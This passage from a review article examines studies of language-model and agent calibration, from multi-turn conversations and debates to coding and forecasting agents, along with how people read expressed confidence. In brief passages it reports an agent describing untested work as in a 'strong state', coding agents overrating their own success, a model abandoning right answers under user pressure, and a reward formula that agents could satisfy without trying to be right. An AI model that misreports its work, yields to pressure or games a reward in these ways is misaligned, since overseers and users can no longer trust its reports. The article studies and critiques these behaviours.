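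Less drift didn't reliably mean better calibration. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and on a small version of MMLU.

| | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | ECE | Small MMLU: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked once, normally | 78.0% | 0.107 | 61.2% | 0.246 |
| Series of answers | 50.0% | 0.127 | 46.0% | 0.176 |
| Series, five seed answers | 78.0% | 0.197 | 61.2% | 0.128 |
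| Extra training, five seed answers | 77.0% | 0.067 | 62.2% | 0.157 |

Seeding reduced drift on both question sets, but it made calibration worse on CommonsenseQA and better on the other set. The extra training then improved calibration on CommonsenseQA, where it gave the best result, and worsened it on the other set. CommonsenseQA also supplied the training questions. The training uses only the model's own later probabilities, not the correct answers, so a model that settles on a wrong answer learns to give it sooner. The paper warns that the method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are true.

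### Confidence over several turns

As new information arrives in a conversation, confidence in the answer should often rise. This is consistent with the martingale property, which applies to a fixed claim, because the answer can change. Suppose a secret city is equally likely to be Canberra or Sydney, and the next hint will reveal which. The probability of Canberra will go to 0 or 1, averaging 0.5, while the probability of the best guess will rise from 0.5 to 1 in either case.

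Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, used guessing games like this one. Four models with up to 72 billion parameters received hints one at a time about an object or a city, and guessed after each hint. The study compared average confidence with average accuracy at each stage of the game and then averaged the gaps. Llama 3.1 8B guessed the city correctly on 15% of turns, and its stated confidence was off by 75 percentage points, so it must have been close to 90% most of the time. Its stated confidence also did not rise as the hints accumulated. Sampling agreement had a smaller gap of 38 points.

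A method the researchers designed gave the smallest gap for this model in the city game, 35 points. They ask the model whether the hints so far rule out every other answer, rather than whether its guess is right, and take the probability of "yes" as its confidence. This confidence also rose much more steadily over the game and better distinguished real hints from placebos such as the exchange "Is this a valid hint?" "Yes." The method suits games in which clues gradually narrow the possibilities, but it could mislead on ordinary questions, since a model may know an answer that nothing in the conversation proves.

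Because the test groups turns by stage, a model could get a perfect result just by stating the average accuracy for each stage. The researchers also kept only games that ended in a correct guess. This selection itself makes accuracy rise across the stages, whereas a real user doesn't know in advance whether a conversation will end well.

Conversation can also make a model's answers and confidence scores less reliable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B a question and then sent it a persuasive message urging it to reconsider. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. After one message, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.26 on trivia, from 0.07 to 0.22 on science questions and by about 0.10 on a third question set. The model abandoned right answers far more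 often than wrong ones. In 23.7% of the conversations where its confidence rose, it had switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

Part of this probably comes from using token probabilities, since a user who argues for a different answer makes the model more likely to write it. In a further comparison that supports this, the researchers scored the second-turn answer as a reply to the original question, without the conversation. Llama's ECE was 0.08. Qwen2.5 7B's was 0.25, compared with 0.33 on trivia when the score included the conversation. Token probabilities from a long chat could therefore be better calibrated if they are recomputed without the conversation.

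The researchers' remedy is a probe on the model's activations, trained to predict how often answers given at the same turn with similar confidence were correct. After the first persuasive message, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.10 for all three models they tested. Training the probe requires labeled conversations in which someone puts the model under similar pressure.

### Debaters who both expect to win

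In a debate that one side must win, the two sides' probabilities of winning should average 50%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used this to test confidence without judging who won. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, held 60 debates on policy questions. After each of three speeches, the models privately stated their chances of winning.

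| | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, told the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

At the end of the debates between different models, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning summed to 167% on average, and in 61.7% of debates both sides put their chances at 75% or higher. The paper's description of this as a logical impossibility is slightly too strong, because the two sides had different information. At each stage a debater had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, and could reasonably have put its chances above 50% after a good one. But every debater could also have foreseen that its opponent was about to speak, and over many debates the average estimate still has to be 50%.

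The most telling case is the debaters who knew their odds were even. Their estimates of winning began at the correct 50% and then rose, mostly at the rebuttal; the further rise at the closing speech could be chance. Human college debaters in an older study were also overconfident, averaging 65%, but their estimates varied far more.

The Martingale Score can miss this kind of drift. If every debater's confidence rose by ten points, the change wouldn't depend on the prior belief, so the slope would be zero. The rise would appear only in β₀, the constant that the score leaves out. Anyone who uses the score should also report the average change.

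The debates also show that it matters whether the model holding a belief is judging the debate or taking part in it. In He and colleagues' forecasting debates, an outside judge read both sides, and its beliefs showed no clear entrenchment. Prasad and Nguyen asked the participants how confident they were, and they grew more certain while hearing objections. A user who wants to know how strong a model's case is might do better to ask a model that hasn't been arguing for it. This fits the evidence that models overrate answers in their own replies.

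### Uncertainty along a chain of reasoning

Some researchers look for warning signs in how a single chain of reasoning develops. They can stop the model after each step and have it answer immediately, several times. The spread of those answers shows how unsettled the model's answer still is. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) calls the resulting sequence of answer distributions an answer-distribution trajectory.

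Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 300 school mathematics problems, taking five answers after each reasoning step and computing their entropy. On the 221 problems where entropy never rose from one step to the next, apart from tiny fluctuations, the final answer was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% on the other 79. The difference was larger for a Mistral model (72.3% against 37.6%) and on a set of harder mathematics problems (63.7% against 30.4%). The total fall in entropy from start to finish did not predict accuracy, because a model can also settle quickly on a wrong answer.

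The link holds for individual items but is modest. Among the first 300 answers, a rise in entropy flagged 42 of the 111 wrong ones, but also 37 right ones. Treated as a score, the flag has an AUROC of about 0.59. Trusting shorter chains more did about as well when Zhao compared the methods over all abstention rates. A majority vote among three or five complete solutions could do slightly better at the same abstention rate. Longer chains have more steps at which entropy can rise, so length might explain part of the effect, but Zhao reports that the flag still predicted correctness after adjusting for length and a measure of difficulty.

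The size of the effect is uncertain too. Three repeats of the experiment gave differences of 5 to 14 percentage points, all smaller than the original 22. On the full set of 1,319 problems, the difference was 11.5 points, but overall accuracy works out to about 90%, compared with 63% on the random sample of 300. Sampling can't produce an accuracy gap that large, so the two runs must have differed in some other way.

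Zhao also found that the ECE of a score based on token probabilities rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. Only longer solutions have an eighth step, and those probably belong to harder problems. Because the score stayed near 0.81 throughout, harder problems alone would have raised its ECE, so the rise does not show that reasoning damages calibration.

The martingale property implies that a rational reasoner's entropy falls on average, but it need not fall at every step. A good reasoner who discovers a mistake should become less certain for a while. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) treats falling entropy as a sign of correctness only where the probability of the true answer rises with it. The paper tests this in 16 models on four question sets, and compares models before and after training for reasoning, since that training may be what links the two changes.

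Other work looks at the model's uncertainty about its next token, which can be measured without generating extra answers. *ERR+* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems this uncertainty falls more sharply in correct chains than in incorrect ones. The evidence is averaged curves for the two groups, which can differ clearly even if individual chains overlap a great deal. The paper also uses falling uncertainty as part of a training reward, which could teach a model to show low uncertainty before it has solved the problem. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) examines sudden disturbances in the next-token probabilities. It argues that two chains with similar average entropy can differ in how unstable they are, and that both the strength and the timing of the instability help predict failure.

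### Instability as an early warning

A more ambitious proposal is to monitor a whole conversation and raise an alarm before the model makes errors. The strongest version relies on the hypothesis that a model's internal coherence breaks down while its replies still look fine. Testing this would require a measure of coherence fixed in advance, conversations with independently checked errors, and evidence that the alarm comes before the replies visibly deteriorate.

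In *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, Pendyala measures a related kind of instability in public conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A simple text classifier estimates how many of seven faults each reply has, such as failing to address the question or giving no justification. An instability index combines three features of recent turns: whether the expected number of faults is rising, how long a run of bad replies has lasted, and how sharply any single fault has increased. Gemini 2.5 Flash separately labels each reply as a failure or not.

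The index predicted failures over the next three turns with an AUROC of 0.806. Failures followed 38% of turns in the lowest of three risk groups, 68% in the middle group and 89% in the highest. The differences were smaller on conversations held back for testing, where the highest group was 1.2 to 1.7 times as likely to fail as the lowest. At the shortest range, one held-back set showed no clear difference.

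These are real measurements, but they don't support the strong hypothesis. The index uses only the visible text, so it rises when the replies have already become worse. It also overlaps with what it predicts, since evasive, incomplete and incoherent replies count against the model in both the classifier and the failure labels. Much of the result may be bad replies following bad replies, as would happen if some conversations were harder than others. Pendyala addresses this by comparing turns within the same conversation, and finds that the index was higher in the five turns before a failure than in the five before those. That is the best evidence of a build-up, though it doesn't show how many failures an alarm based on the index would catch. It would be useful to compare the index with the simplest forecast, that a conversation whose last reply was bad will soon produce another bad reply.

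Failures were also very common in this material, at 46% of replies. If an alarm went off before 80% of failures and 30% of acceptable replies, 69% of its alarms would be right at that failure rate. If only 5% of replies were failures, 12% of its alarms would be right. A company with a newer and more reliable model would therefore have to measure the rate of false alarms on its own conversations before using such an index to interrupt them.

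## Evidence from agents, professional use and ordinary users

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or web search. Its user wants to know whether the whole task will succeed, ideally before paying for an hour of work. This is harder to predict than whether a single answer is right, because the outcome depends on steps the agent hasn't taken yet.

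### Coding agents' predictions of success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require changes to several files. Other copies of the same model estimated the chance of success before and after each attempt. Beforehand, they could read the existing code but not run it. Afterwards, they reviewed the finished change, also without running anything, and in one version they had to look for bugs first. The table gives the average prediction, with AUROC in brackets.

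| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| Afterwards | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Afterwards, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

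Nearly all the predictions were far too high, and none separated successes from failures well. For all three models, estimates made before the attempt ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews made afterwards, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. As the work went on, Claude's predictions fell below its actual success rate, but they were of little use because they were almost as low on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed.

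Looking for bugs improved calibration, but for GPT it did so only by lowering every estimate by about the same amount. Ordinary recalibration worked better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for looking for bugs. Since the AUROC was only 0.58, the recalibrated score must have been close to 35% for almost every task.

Models' tendency to overrate their own answers doesn't explain the result. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own changes at 74% and Gemini's at 51%, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes higher than its own, at 91% compared with 72%. Both may have been partly right, since GPT succeeded more often on the full set of tasks.

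Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence rose even on tasks they would fail, though more slowly than on tasks they would solve. Only four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first step, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

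Another of their experiments shows how overconfidence can lose money. A model received nine offers of programming work in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn an average of 50 cents per offer received. The models' decisions largely made sense given the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high. After seeing some of its own failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to turn down about half the offers. Its AUROC did not improve, but its profits rose because it could already rank the tasks somewhat and now declined the ones it was less likely to complete.

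Newer models are not always overconfident. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and rated their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the tests that determined the real score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average. Of the two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol rated itself in the mid-90s on several programs where it had scored below 50, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. But Claude Opus 5's work scored 96.8% overall, which left little room to overrate it, and models are also underconfident on easy question sets. On one hard program, however, both newer models estimated about 70%, and the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

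Agents also express optimism without being asked for a confidence score. An agent in *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research tasks, described its system as being in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline method. The agent had just changed the code or started a job, and had not checked the result.

### When an agent's confidence becomes informative

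Results are better for agents that search the web for obscure facts. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models state their confidence at every step of such searches. At the last step, the AUROC averaged 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any score based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

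The likely reason is that the agents kept changing direction. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, 87% of runs included at least one explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per run. Halfway through a run, an agent's confidence often concerned a lead it later dropped. On command-line tasks, where an agent's actions leave lasting changes and it switches approach less often, the halfway AUROC was higher, at 0.66 to 0.78. The AUROC at the end was 0.79 to 0.87.

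This is much better than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for ordinary reviews of finished code. This may be because Li and colleagues' agents had seen the results of their own searches and commands, while the reviewers could only read the code. The studies also used different models and tasks, so this explanation is uncertain.

An agent's confidence can also look informative because failing runs tend to be long. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state the probability of eventual success at each step of text games and simulated shopping. Training raised its AUROC from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a predictor given only the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86 and outperformed the trained model in two of the three environments. After controlling for these two factors,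 the trained model's confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so it contained some information beyond them.

In a further experiment, Hathidara compared several attempts at the same task. From the first step, the trained agent's score indicated which tasks the agent was likely to fail, but was much worse at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such a score can help decide which tasks to give to a person, but it is less useful for deciding when to abandon an attempt and start again.

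### How tools change confidence

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared a 3-billion-parameter model without tools, with a tool it was told to use, and after reinforcement learning in using the tool. They measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions. On one set of trivia questions, confidence rose from 0.88 without search to 0.90 with it and 0.95 after training. On a set of mathematics problems, confidence fell from 0.97 without tools to 0.91 with a tool for running code and 0.89 after training.

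Their explanation is that code often fails with a visible error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. This is plausible, but the experiment tested the code tool on mathematics and the search tool on trivia, so the difference might come partly from the subject. Before training, the code tool also reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems from 63% to 49%, which could have justifiably lowered the model's confidence.

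The finding also doesn't show that search makes calibration worse overall. On the trivia questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% after training. Confidence rose far less, so the gap between them probably shrank. But errors remain, and a user who sees that the agent has searched shouldn't take its confidence as a sign that the search found the answer.

Xuan and colleagues then rewarded agents for both correct answers and accurate confidence. Damani and colleagues' formula cut the small model's accuracy on the trivia questions from 43.1% to 22.3%. Under that formula, a right answer earns no more than a wrong one when both are given with zero confidence, so an agent can avoid penalties without trying to be right. A new formula gave every right answer at least one point and every wrong answer at most zero. It reduced ECE from 0.53 to 0.30 and kept accuracy at 45.5%.

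### Forecasting agents and market prices

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, asked ten models for forecasts on 150 markets from the betting exchange Kalshi, at five points between each market's opening and its close. Every model forecast each question with and without web search, and never saw the market price. The researchers compared the forecasts with the price at the time, using

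skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A positive score means the model beat the market. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 scored +0.17 just after opening, −0.14 halfway through and −0.83 just before closing. The other nine models also did much worse against the market at the end than at the start.

A model's skill can fall even when its forecasts improve, because the market's forecasts also improve and their errors can be very small near the close. If the market's Brier score fell from 0.20 to 0.05 while a model's fell from 0.17 to 0.09, the model's skill would drop from +0.15 to −0.80, although its error had nearly halved.

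Search improved every model's overall skill, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. On the 30 political markets, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market price when it forecast without search (−0.005) and did much worse with search (−0.484). The study gives no margins of error, and its five forecasts for each market are not independent, so results for a single category are only suggestive.

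Market prices also helped to show when a model's forecasts were reliable. When Claude's forecast differed from the market price by more than 20 percentage points, it was more accurate than the price 81% of the time if the price was between 40% and 60%, but only 20% of the time if the price was below 10% or above 90%. Someone who knows the price could therefore use it to decide when to ignore the model, without relying on the model's assessment of its own reliability.

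### Deciding which answers a person should check

An engineering manager who wanted to use language models in critical work such as aerospace describes a small test in *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, calculated the total playing time of a season in each of eight sports leagues, five times per league, in two separate runs. The models' stated confidence did not track their accuracy. Gemini once stated at least 90% confidence in an answer that was almost 30% off.

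Agreement among the five answers did much better. Measured as one minus the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, it explained 94% of the variation in average accuracy across the 64 sets of five answers. Much of this is arithmetic, however, because when most of the answers are right, a bad outlier lowers both numbers. If four answers are right and the fifth is 30% too low, average accuracy is 94% and the agreement score is about 87%. If the fifth is only 10% too low, the figures are 98% and 96%. The test provides less evidence about the more dangerous case in which all five answers are wrong. Some of the exceptions were of this kind, as a model that didn't know how many games a league had played sometimes made a similar guess each time.

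The author therefore recommends first asking the model a simple question about the topic with web search switched off, and not using the model for that topic if it can't answer. This procedure worked on the half of the data set aside for testing, but that half used the same leagues and questions as the other, so the result doesn't show that the procedure would work for engineering.

Anyone setting up a review process needs to know how many errors it will catch, how many it will miss, and how many right answers people will check unnecessarily. Li and colleagues' results can be used to estimate these numbers roughly, although they come from benchmark questions rather than a workplace. The table applies their average detection rates to 1,000 answers, of which 620 are wrong, the same proportion as in their tests. It assumes that a person checks every answer with confidence below the threshold.

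| Threshold | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Right answers checked | Share wrong among unchecked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, at the end | 285 | 335 | 15 | 48% |
| 90%, at the end | 471 | 149 | 64 | 32% |
| 90%, halfway | 595 | 25 | 335 | 36% |

A low score at the end of a task is a very good reason to check the answer. But about a third of the answers that pass even the stricter threshold are wrong, so a high score is a poor reason to skip the check. Halfway through a task, the same threshold flags nearly every failure, but only because it flags 93% of all runs.

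These numbers change when the threshold is used in a new setting. At the end of a task, the 90% threshold flags 76% of wrong answers and about 17% of right ones. Suppose a hospital adopts it for a system that is wrong only 10% of the time, and both percentages stay the same. Out of 1,000 answers, staff would catch 76 errors, miss 24 and check 152 right answers. Only a third of the answers they checked would be wrong, compared with 88% in the original tests. If most flags are false, staff may stop taking them seriously.

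In practice the percentages will probably change too, because calibration often doesn't carry over to new questions. Changing the tool alone can alter the error rate. One of Xuan and colleagues' trained agents answered 41% of a set of factual questions correctly when it searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and 71% when it searched the live web. The second hospital, or the same hospital after a software update, therefore has to check a sample of its own answers before it sets the threshold.

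### How people read expressed confidence

Most people who use a chatbot never see a confidence score and judge the answer by its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 participants could do this. Each participant saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' token-based confidence, which the participants couldn't see.

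People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The models' own scores also distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than people did.

Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that would spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect higher accuracy. The choice of questions can't explain the effect of length, though, because the researchers deliberately varied the length of the explanations.

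In a second experiment, explanations began with wording that expressed low, medium or high certainty. When this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People improved because the wording gave them information that the ordinary explanations had left out, not because the models had become more accurate.

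More detailed displays of uncertainty don't always help users. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared different kinds in a large experiment. When people saw uncertainty for individual tokens, they agreed with the AI more often but were no better at detecting its errors. When they saw it for the relations stated in an answer, they clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches and reported relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. People can thus end up relying on a display meant to encourage caution instead of checking the answer.

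How well people's confidence matches their accuracy may depend less on the type of explanation they see than on the subject. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed this match, which was better on census data than on data about students.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which seeing confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but didn't improve their decisions, because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score. The scores help only if users can treat low-scoring answers differently, such as by checking them.

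Suppose that checking an answer takes five minutes and always reveals an error, while an undetected error costs an hour. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is more than one in twelve, which means when confidence is below about 92%. Now take a perfectly calibrated system that gives 98% to 500 answers and 70% to another 500:

| What the user does | Time checking | Time lost to errors | Total |
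|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 hours | 160 hours | 160 hours |
| Checks everything | 83 hours | 0 hours | 83 hours |
| Checks only the answers scored 70% | 42 hours | 10 hours | 52 hours |

The scores save 31 hours compared with checking everything, but only if the user sees them and checks the lower-scoring half. If the software hides the scores, or the user reads 70% as "probably fine", good calibration makes no difference. The scores also wouldn't change anything if all of them were above 92%, since the user would then have no reason to check any answer.

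### What records of use leave out

Companies that run chatbots have records of millions of conversations, far more than an experiment with a few hundred people can provide. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these records show what users say next, but largely not what they believe or later decide. A user who thanks the chatbot and leaves may have accepted a wrong answer, checked it elsewhere or ignored it.

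The larger problem is that a confidence score can influence which answers people choose to check. Suppose a system assigns 95% confidence to 9,000 answers, of which 900 are wrong, and 50% confidence to another 1,000, of which 500 are wrong. Users check a random 1% of the first group and a random 40% of the second. They find 9 errors in the first group and 200 in the second.

Although 64% of the mistakes have high scores, 96% of the reported ones have low scores, so a company that looked only at reports would conclude that the score catches nearly every mistake. The company could correct for this if it knew how many high-scoring and low-scoring answers users had checked, and if users had picked at random among answers with the same score. Usually it doesn't know how many they checked or how they picked them. People tend to check answers that look wrong, so even the error rate among checked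 answers with the same score can be misleading.

Somebody has to check a random sample of high-scoring answers, including those nobody doubted, to find out how reliable high scores are. This takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If a hospital checked 300 random answers scored 95% or higher and found no errors, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of such answers were wrong.
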